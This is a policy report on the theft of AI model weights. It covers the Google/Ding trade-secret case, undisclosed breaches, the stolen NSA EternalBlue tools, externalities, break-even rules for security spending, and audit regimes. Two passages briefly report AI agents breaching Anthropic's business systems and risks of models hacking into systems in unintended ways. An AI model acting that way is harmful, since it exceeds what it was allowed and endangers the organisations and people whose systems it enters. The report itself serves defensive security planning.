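Earlier thefts and leaks are weaker evidence about consequences. No one has demonstrated harm from the LLaMA leak, which suggests that leaking a model of modest ability, soon before comparable models become free, does little measurable damage. This is almost no evidence about the damage from leaking a 2026 model that can find serious flaws in widely used software. Some harm from LLaMA may also have gone undetected, because a fraudulent email doesn't show which model wrote it.

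### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the computing systems that train large AI models. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* lists seven categories of trade secrets about chips, networking and supercomputer software, but does not list model weights.

The Wire China, a publication that covers Chinese business, describes the trial evidence. Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal site into a notes application, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He made the first uploads in May 2022, the month he spoke with the chairman of a Chinese start-up that later offered him a job. He uploaded more than 14,000 pages in total, and prosecutors said 2,425 of them contained trade secrets. He later founded a company, Zhisuan, and told investors in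 Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing systems of that size.

Google took about 19 months to discover what Ding had done. Its monitoring software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day, and his copying method removed the labels that the software relied on. In early December 2023, a Google investigator questioned Ding about 66 uploaded files, but closed the case after he signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. Three weeks later, someone outside the company told Google about the presentation in Beijing.

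A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). On September 1, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

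MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes that Ding is appealing his conviction. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges. On October 19 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

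The two sides valued the theft very differently. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that prosecutors pointed to a decade of work and millions of dollars of investment. The defence argued that Google had suffered no actual loss, which would have meant a sentencing range of zero to six months, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Both sides accepted a figure of $189,000 if the judge ordered restitution, according to World Journal's *竊AI機密 前谷歌華人工程師丁林偉求刑5年 間諜罪因證據不足推翻*.

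These positions conflict less than they seem to, because prosecutors were describing what the secrets had cost to create and the defence what Google had lost by the time of sentencing. Google still had the technology, and prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone or even opened them after the upload. A defence expert also thought it very implausible that anyone could replicate Google's system from the documents.

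A reviewer needs to know the loss that would have followed if Ding had built the system and sold it, and neither measure gives that. The $189,000 is the cost of a theft that had not produced a working product by the time Ding was arrested, so using it to score the theft of weights would probably understate the consequence. Stolen weights are also easier to exploit than techniques like Google's.

An older Google case shows how much a valuation depends on its purpose. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on the company's self-driving car project, downloaded thousands of files in 2016 before leaving and later joined Uber. He pleaded guilty to stealing one of them, an internal progress report, and the Justice Department says he accepted up to $1.5 million as a reasonable estimate of the loss. Uber had already settled a civil lawsuit by Google's sister company Waymo for shares worth about $245 million.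 That is more than 160 times the criminal figure, though the settlement covered more secrets and reflected what both companies thought a trial might cost them.

### Thefts that nobody discovers

Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of a closed model's weights as of December 2025. Two well-publicised incidents in October 2026 added no confirmed case. In one, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign of access to its weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty.

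The other was an intrusion at Anthropic. Researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had taken under 12 hours to enter the company's business systems through another firm's software, and had reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. The company said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

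If the companies published their costs from incidents like these, a reviewer could use them to fill in parts of the FAIR table, mainly response and reputation. The intrusion also shows that someone can get into a developer's business systems without reaching its weights, so a reviewer should score access to each as a separate event. Cathedral and Anthropic both had an interest in how serious the intrusion looked, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic sells a product that customers have to trust.

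The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. Suppose attackers had stolen weights three times and each theft had a 20 percent chance of becoming public. The chance that nobody outside would know about any of them is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51 percent

A company may discover an incident and not announce it. Cade Metz reported in the New York Times in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. OpenAI told its employees and board in April 2023 but not the public, because the hacker had taken no customer information.

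The missing cases probably also differ from the known ones. Anyone can see a public leak, and Ding advertised his experience with Google's systems on stage. A spy agency that copied a model and used it only for its own research might leave no trace. The record therefore contains too few of the thefts that could cause the greatest strategic loss, so a reviewer who averaged the known cases would underestimate that loss.

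There is still a limit to how many secret thefts a reviewer can assume. If criminals had been widely using a stolen frontier model for a year, someone would probably have noticed it for sale. The absence of such reports is reasonable evidence against thefts followed by large-scale, open misuse, but much weaker evidence against theft by states.

### The stolen NSA hacking tools

The NSA case is the closest precedent for the theft of a file containing a dangerous capability. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began offering tools it had obtained from the agency. How the group got them is still not publicly known. On April 14, 2017, it published a collection that included EternalBlue, a program that could take over a computer through a flaw in Windows file sharing, without the user clicking on anything.

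Four weeks later, attackers released WannaCry, which used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June 2017, Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, which entered companies through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and spread across their networks around the world. NotPetya also displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files by paying.

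The best-known damage estimates differ in what they count. Cyence, a company that modelled cyber losses for insurers, estimated the damage from WannaCry within days. The UK health department published another estimate for the National Health Service (NHS) in 2018, and Ghafur and colleagues (2019) used hospital records to measure the care that English hospitals didn't deliver. For NotPetya, most people cite Andy Greenberg's Wired article *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018).

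| Attack | What the estimate counts | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | Losses worldwide | Up to $4 billion | Cyence |
| WannaCry | Lost NHS output and IT support | £92 million | UK health department |
| WannaCry | Lost activity at infected hospitals | £5.9 million | Ghafur and colleagues |
| NotPetya | Losses worldwide | More than $10 billion | White House assessment, reported by Greenberg |
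| NotPetya | Losses at six large companies | About $2.3 billion | Company figures collected by Greenberg |

The worldwide totals are the least reliable. Cyence used a model to produce its estimate before most victims knew what they had lost. Tom Bossert, a former White House adviser, confirmed the $10 billion figure to Greenberg, but the government didn't publish the calculation. The six companies' losses account for less than a quarter of that figure. The rest might be real losses at thousands of smaller victims, or the total might be too high.

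Even a single victim's loss can be uncertain. Greenberg gives $870 million for the drug company Merck, which later claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers. The health department's estimate for the NHS is more than 15 times that of Ghafur and colleagues, mainly because about four fifths of it was the cost of IT support, which they did not count. They also found no increase in deaths. Both estimates could be right, but quoting either as "the cost to the NHS" would mislead readers.

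The theft of the tools may account for nearly all of the harm WannaCry caused. The security company Symantec found that attackers had used an almost identical version of the ransomware in February, March and April 2017. That version spread with stolen passwords instead of EternalBlue and infected only a small number of organisations. This is an unusually good comparison for estimating marginal harm, because the attackers and the ransomware stayed much the same and the main change was the addition of the stolen exploit.

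The theft's share of the damage from NotPetya is less clear. NotPetya collected passwords from infected computers and used them to reach others, including computers that EternalBlue could no longer attack. It would still have done serious damage without the NSA's tools. A reviewer who attributed the full $10 billion to the theft would overstate its consequences, perhaps by a lot.

In 2019 Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of some of the NSA's tools since at least March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. A review of the public record during that year would have found no loss. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools after observing them in an attack.

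The comparison could understate or overstate the harm from stolen model weights. Microsoft, reportedly warned by the NSA, had released a patch for the flaw a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, and computers with the patch were safe from that tool. No single patch would protect against a stolen model that can find new flaws. But WannaCry spread automatically and needed no computing power of its own, while someone with stolen weights needs expensive chips and still has to plan an attack.

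The NSA's warning also shows that an owner that learns of a theft early can reduce the harm, even though it can't recover the file. An AI developer might do this by using its own copy of the model to look for the software flaws that a thief would find, and reporting them to the software's makers.

### Why owners protect too little

The NSA has never published what the theft cost it. It lost tools that had taken years to develop, and probably some of the intelligence operations that depended on them. If that loss was $1 billion, then by the published totals, WannaCry and NotPetya cost everyone else up to 14 times as much. If only half of that was due to the theft, outsiders still lost up to seven times as much as the NSA.

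The loss also spread well beyond the computers that the attackers reached. In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023) found that the effects on customers of the companies NotPetya hit directly amplified the original drop in profits fourfold. A hospital or shipping company could therefore lose money through a supplier because of a theft from an agency it had never dealt with.

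Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and its effect on security spending is easy to calculate. Suppose a theft of weights would cost a developer $150 million, as in the FAIR example, and everyone else $1.5 billion. Suppose also that an upgrade costing $40 million a year would reduce the yearly chance of theft by 6 percentage points.

| Whose losses count | Loss from a theft | Expected loss prevented each year |
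|---|---|---|
| The developer's only | $150 million | $9 million |
| Everyone's | $1.65 billion | $99 million |

A developer that counts only its own loss will reject the upgrade because it costs more than it would save the developer, even though it would prevent total losses worth more than twice its cost.

Lawsuits could close part of this gap by making the developer pay for harm to others. But a victim would have to show that an attacker used the stolen model, and that the attack would have failed or done less damage without it. The WannaCry comparison was possible only because an earlier version of the same ransomware existed. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so a possible $2 trillion loss would affect its finances no more than any other loss large enough to bankrupt it.

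A developer's own estimate can also overstate the total harm when the loss is mainly commercial. If a rival uses stolen technology to sell a similar service at a lower price, the developer's lost profit is partly a gain for the rival and its customers. Google's investment in its chips gave it a reason to protect them, but not everyone would have lost if a second company had been able to build such systems. The LLaMA leak gave thousands of programmers something useful and cost Meta very little. However, frequent theft might discourage companies from investing in research, which would offset some of these gains.

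A reviewer can deal with both errors by recording the developer's losses, other people's losses and any offsetting gains on separate lines. For an older model that only a competitor would want, the developer's losses may be the largest of the three. If a model can attack power grids or help someone make a biological weapon, other people's losses will probably be much larger than the developer's, and nobody at the developer is paid to estimate them.

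## How should a consequence estimate change the security decision?

To decide on a security upgrade, a reviewer usually needs to know only whether the average loss from a theft is above or below the amount at which the upgrade pays for itself.

### The break-even rule

Let p₀ be the yearly chance of theft without the upgrade, p₁ the chance with it, L the average loss from a theft and C the yearly cost. The upgrade is worth buying if:

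(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Dividing by the fall in probability gives the break-even loss:

Break-even loss = C ÷ (p₀ − p₁)

Suppose an upgrade costs $60 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5 percent to 2 percent. The break-even loss is $60 million ÷ 0.03, or $2 billion, so a reviewer should reject the upgrade only if they expect a smaller average loss from a theft. Reviewers who estimate $5 billion and $500 billion should both recommend it. The average includes rare, very costly outcomes, so the upgrade can be worth buying even if most thefts would cost much less than $2 billion.

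Reviewers can solve the same formula for whichever input is least certain. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) solves it for probability, to find when a company should pay for information about likely attackers. In a finance scenario where that information cut expected losses by 20 percent, the spending broke even only if the yearly chance of a serious incident was above 34.4 percent.

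Counting losses to the public can reverse the decision here too. If a theft would cost the developer $800 million and the public $4 billion, the upgrade prevents only $24 million a year of the developer's expected losses, but $144 million a year in total.

If a government paid a little over $36 million of the yearly cost, the upgrade would be worthwhile for the developer and would prevent $120 million a year in expected losses to others. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked public-private partnerships, including joint investment in security that no organisation could achieve alone, sixth in importance.

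If the possible losses fall on both sides of $2 billion, the reviewer can calculate how much further research would be worth. Suppose the loss is equally likely to be $1 billion or $4 billion. The average is $2.5 billion, so without more research the developer should buy the upgrade, for an expected net gain of $15 million a year. If research could show which figure was right, the developer would buy only in the $4 billion case and gain $60 million a year half the time, or $30 million on average. The research is therefore worth up to $15 million for each year the decision lasts. If the whole range were above $2 billion, a better estimate of the loss would be worth nothing for this decision, because the developer would buy the upgrade either way.

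The break-even loss depends just as much on the estimated fall in the probability of theft. If the upgrade only cut it from 5 percent to 4 percent, the break-even loss would be $6 billion.

### Why passing the test is not enough

An upgrade can pass the break-even test and still be the wrong one to buy. Suppose the first $20 million of the $60 million cuts the chance of theft from 5 percent to 3 percent, and the other $40 million cuts it from 3 percent to 2 percent. With an average loss of $3 billion:

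| Purchase | Expected loss prevented | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part only | $60 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| Whole upgrade | $90 million | $60 million | $30 million |

The second part has its own break-even loss of $4 billion. A reviewer should therefore test each part that the developer could buy on its own.

Economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb reached a general version of this result. In their model, a company chooses the spending that maximises its expected net benefit, and *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) notes that this amount is always less than the expected loss without any spending. *SECAdvisor* (2023), which describes a planning tool based partly on the model, gives a tighter limit of 37 percent of that loss for the kinds of relationship between spending and security that Gordon and Loeb studied. In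 the example, the expected loss is 5 percent of $3 billion, or $150 million, so the limit is about $56 million and the $60 million upgrade slightly exceeds it.

In the model, each extra dollar reduces the probability of a breach by less than the one before. That may not be true of defences against a capable state. Suppose a developer is considering three measures at $20 million each. Any one of them cuts the chance of theft by only 0.2 percentage points, because the attacker uses one of the routes still open, but all three together cut it by 3 points. The break-even loss is $10 billion for each measure tested separately, but $2 billion for the three tested together. A reviewer who tested the measures only one at a time could therefore reject all three even though the set was worth buying.

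### Losses that nobody can reverse

A 1 percent chance of losing $10 billion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $100 million, but most organisations would pay more than $100 million to avoid that chance. For this reason, *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) treats expected loss as a lower bound on the security cost for organisations with standard attitudes to risk. The paper models companies deciding how widely to deploy AI. In some cases their best choice is not to deploy it at all, because a breach would be too damaging at their level of readiness. Similarly, a developer could postpone a training run or keep a model out of its less secure buildings, options that a list of security upgrades would leave out.

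Because a theft can't be undone, wrongly rejecting a security upgrade can also be worse than wrongly buying one. Suppose a reviewer can't tell whether a theft would cost $500 million or $50 billion. If the developer buys the $60 million upgrade and the lower figure is right, it wastes $45 million a year but can cancel the upgrade next year. If the developer doesn't buy the upgrade and the higher figure is right, it gives up a net benefit of $1.44 billion a year, and buying the upgrade after a theft won't reverse the damage. By expected loss alone, the upgrade is worth buying unless the chance of the higher figure is below about 3 percent.

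This kind of argument needs a limit, because a reviewer who imagines a large enough loss can justify almost any spending. If the higher figure were $2 trillion, a chance of less than one in a thousand would be enough. The reviewer should have to describe how a theft would lead to the higher figure and what evidence supports each step.

### Rules that need no estimate of the loss

A developer could instead protect its weights against the worst attack it considers plausible, whatever the estimated loss. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, includes such a standard in a possible government regime for AI developers. Developers of the highest-risk models would have to prevent sophisticated state attackers from accessing, copying or altering the weights. US nuclear power plants already follow a similar rule, under which the regulator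 describes the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat.

Another rule requires a developer to reach a set level of security once a model crosses a capability threshold. The three rules can lead to different decisions about the same $60 million upgrade, as these invented models show.

| Model | Average loss from theft | Break-even rule | Worst plausible attack | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
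| Newest model, very good at finding software flaws | $10 billion | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| Specialised model with high commercial value, below every threshold | $3 billion | Buy | Buy | Don't buy |
| Last year's model, above a threshold that open-weight models have since crossed | $200 million | Don't buy | Buy | Buy |

The break-even rule works best for losses that a developer can measure and recover from, such as outages, and for choosing between upgrades that stop similar attackers. It is least reliable for theft by a state, because the reviewer has poor estimates of both the probability and the loss.

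Planning for the worst plausible attack doesn't require estimating its probability. It also works well against attackers who look for the weakest point, since the developer has to close every route the chosen attacker could use. However, someone still has to decide which attacks are plausible and which models deserve the protection. Applying the rule to every model would be extremely expensive.

A capability threshold is better when a developer can test what a model can do but has little idea how serious the consequences of a theft would be. The threshold fails for the specialised model in the table, whose theft would be serious for reasons that the tests don't cover.

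Because losses can be irreversible and the data are poor, it seems best to combine the rules. A threshold could set the minimum protection, and the worst plausible attack could guide the design. The developer would then use the break-even rule to justify additional protection, including for models below the thresholds. It should be more reluctant to use that rule to remove protection, since an underestimate could lead to an irreversible theft. Last year's model might be an exception if the developer had confirmed through its own tests that the open-weight models could do the same harm.

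### Estimating losses from future models

For a facility that takes years to build, the break-even rule has to use the loss from theft of future models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some measures against highly capable states might require government support and years of preparation. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the US government ensure protections are in place before developers build sufficiently capable systems.

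Suppose that the theft of a developer's newest model would cause $500 million in harm today, and that this figure doubles every year. A new facility takes three years to build, costs $60 million a year once it opens, and reduces the chance of theft by 3 percentage points.

| Years from now | Loss from a theft | Expected loss the facility would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.5 billion | $15 million |
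| 1 | $1 billion | $30 million |
| 2 | $2 billion | $60 million |
| 3 | $4 billion | $120 million |
| 4 | $8 billion | $240 million |
| 5 | $16 billion | $480 million |

Delaying the facility would lose the developer more than it saves, even though the facility isn't worth its cost when judged by today's model. If the developer waits until the loss reaches $2 billion before it starts building, the facility won't open until year 5. Compared with starting now, the developer saves two years of costs, or $120 million, but gives up $360 million in expected protection.

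The conclusion depends on how fast the loss grows. If it stopped growing at $1 billion, perhaps because open-weight models kept pace, the facility would prevent only $30 million a year in expected losses and would never pay for itself. A developer can limit this risk by spending in stages. It could begin with the design and the power supply, which take a long time but cost relatively little, and decide on the rest a year later with newer evidence. The reviewer should therefore estimate the loss for each year in which the developer must make a major commitment.

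If a model is ready before the building is, the developer has to choose between delaying the model and accepting the risk. A one-year delay would probably cost far more than $60 million, which is another reason to start work on the building early.

### Reducing the loss itself

Some measures reduce the harm from a theft instead of its likelihood. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalization, dividing knowledge so that few people or systems hold all of it. If a developer keeps its training techniques in five separate compartments, an intruder who enters one gets perhaps a fifth of the techniques, and that fifth may be worth less than a fifth of the total if the techniques only work well together. Compartmentalization also slows the developer's research, because its staff can't see as much of one another's work.

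Compartmentalization is harder with weights because a single file contains most of the value. A developer can still store the weights apart from the training code and the software that runs the model efficiently, so that a thief who steals only the weights has to rebuild both. This would delay a capable thief but probably not stop one.

Keeping copies of the weights at fewer sites reduces the chance of theft. If each site has an independent 1 percent yearly chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 5.9 percent with six sites and 2 percent with two. Limiting each site to the models it needs reduces the loss from a theft, since an intruder might then take one model instead of five. Developers could also delete versions they no longer use, especially any from before refusal training.

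A plan for responding to a theft can reduce the loss further. It should name the person who decides whether a theft has probably happened and list whom to warn, such as government agencies, cloud companies that might notice someone running the model, and makers of software that the model could attack. Wasil and colleagues recommend that the US government prepare plans for specific AI emergencies, with regular drills and triggers for activating the plans. They also warn that the theft of a powerful model's weights could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond, so a plan is a poor substitute for preventing the theft.

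Participants in *AI Security Priorities* ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, though not in the top ten for importance, which fits a measure that is cheap but limited. Suppose a theft causes an average loss of $4 billion, the developer has a 30 percent chance of discovering it in time to act, and acting in time would prevent half of the loss. An incident response plan then reduces the average loss by 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 percent, which is $600 million. With a 2 percent yearly chance of theft, the plan saves an average of $12 million a year, far more than a few drills would cost. The savings would be larger for a public leak, which the developer would soon notice, than for a secret theft by a spy agency.

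A reviewer can't simply add up the benefits of separate measures. Suppose a $30 million package of compartments and storage limits cuts the average loss from $4 billion to $3 billion.

| Purchase | Expected loss each year | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200 million | $0 | $200 million |
| Loss-reducing package | $150 million | $30 million | $180 million |
| $60 million upgrade | $80 million | $60 million | $140 million |
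| Both | $60 million | $90 million | $150 million |

The package is worth buying on its own. After the upgrade, however, thefts are rarer, so the package would save only $20 million a year, which is less than it costs.

### What to record

A written record lets later readers check the decision and tells them when to reconsider it. This is an invented example for one event:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
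| Event | An employee copies the newest model's weights and sells them to criminals |
| Who is harmed | The developer, companies that the criminals extort, and those companies' customers |
| Range of loss | Developer: $100 million to $400 million. Others: $1 billion to $20 billion. Average total: $5 billion |
| Decision | Buy the $60 million upgrade, which breaks even at $2 billion |
| Evidence | Tests of the model without safeguards, insurance data on extortion, estimates from two outside experts |
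| Assumptions | No open-weight model matches this one for four months, and the criminals can rent enough chips |
| Next revision | March 1, 2027, or as soon as an assumption fails |

Because the range starts below the break-even loss, a reader can see that the decision depends on the average and can ask how the reviewer calculated it. The record should also state the probabilities separately from the losses, because multiplying them into one score hides both. If reviewers disagreed, their separate estimates are more useful than a compromise figure.

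The last row is based on a proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. A consequence estimate could become outdated well before its scheduled revision if a new open-weight model is released or the developer trains its own model further.

The record would help a thief choose what to steal, so the developer has to protect it as well. The developer could publish a summary and show the full version to an auditor.

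### Who checks the estimate?

None of the following schemes clearly requires a developer to estimate the consequences of weight theft. Mitch and colleagues compare security rules in several American industries and use them to design possible regimes for AI. Brundage and colleagues propose private audits of AI companies. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires yearly independent audits from 2028. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the first deadlines under a voluntary agreement between the White House and six companies.

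| Scheme | What determines the protection | Who checks | Consequence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The regulator's rules and licences | Government inspectors | The regulator estimates costs and benefits when it proposes rules |
| Chemical plants, until 2023 | The type and quantity of chemicals, then a plan for each site | Government inspectors | Quantity partly stands in for consequence |
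| Health records | Fixed rules and the provider's own risk assessment | Government audits of a sample, and investigations | Part of the risk assessment |
| RAND's possible government regime for AI | Computing power used in training | Government inspectors and testers | Not required; the developers of larger models assess vulnerability |
| Proposed frontier AI audits | Company policies, regulations and best practice | Private auditors | Not among the proposal's design principles |
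| Illinois law | The developer's published framework | An independent auditor | Required only as a test for catastrophic risk |
| White House accord | The company's own controls | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Not required |

The health sector comes closest to requiring one, but its experience shows the limits of such a requirement. Mitch and colleagues report that smaller health care providers had trouble completing their risk assessments because they lacked expertise. For years the health department relied mainly on providers' self-assessments, and when it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. Defense Department contractors also vouched for their own cybersecurity, and audits in 2019 found that some didn't use multifactor authentication. Mitch and colleagues could not determine which regimes produce the best security, because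 too little data is public.

RAND's possible AI regime would put models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations in the top tier. An inspector can check that number more easily than an estimate of harm. But the number doesn't change when an open-weight model catches up, and two models trained with equal computing power can differ greatly in what a thief could do with them. The regime could still change the earlier break-even calculation, in which the developer fell $36 million short of justifying the upgrade. The study's example penalty for critical violations starts at $10 million and adds $5 million a day, so it would exceed $36 million within six days. The penalty would persuade the developer only if it expected inspectors to find the violation.

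Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would cover model theft. An auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with regulations, industry best practice and the company's own policies. The auditor could therefore examine a consequence estimate if the company's policy called for one, but a company without such a policy might pass without an estimate. The proposal has four levels of assurance. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lowest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

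Illinois's governor signed the state's law on July 6, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models exceed the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish how they secure unreleased weights and how they assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which the law defines much as California's does. An auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied. A developer could pass this audit without estimating how much more harm a stolen copy would do than the same model with its safeguards in place.

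The law's figure of $1 billion in property damage is also a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on security. Cutting the annual chance of a $1 billion loss by 3 percentage points is worth $30 million a year, half the cost of the upgrade in the example. A legally catastrophic loss might therefore not justify the upgrade unless the reviewer also counted deaths and injuries or gave extra weight to irreversible harm.

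The White House accord has the earliest dates. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. Each also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. But the accord is mainly about how models behave. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats among the risks to monitor, along with models that hack into systems in unintended ways. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is not legally binding and sets no detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test.

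That leaves room for a company to include consequence estimates voluntarily. *AI Security Priorities* ranks developing auditing protocols seventh in importance, though some of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits. An auditor could check that the developer had scored each model separately, counted losses to the public and revised its figures on time, but couldn't confirm that a theft would cost $5 billion. They could also test some of the assumptions, for example by running the newest open-weight model on the tests the developer used on its own model.
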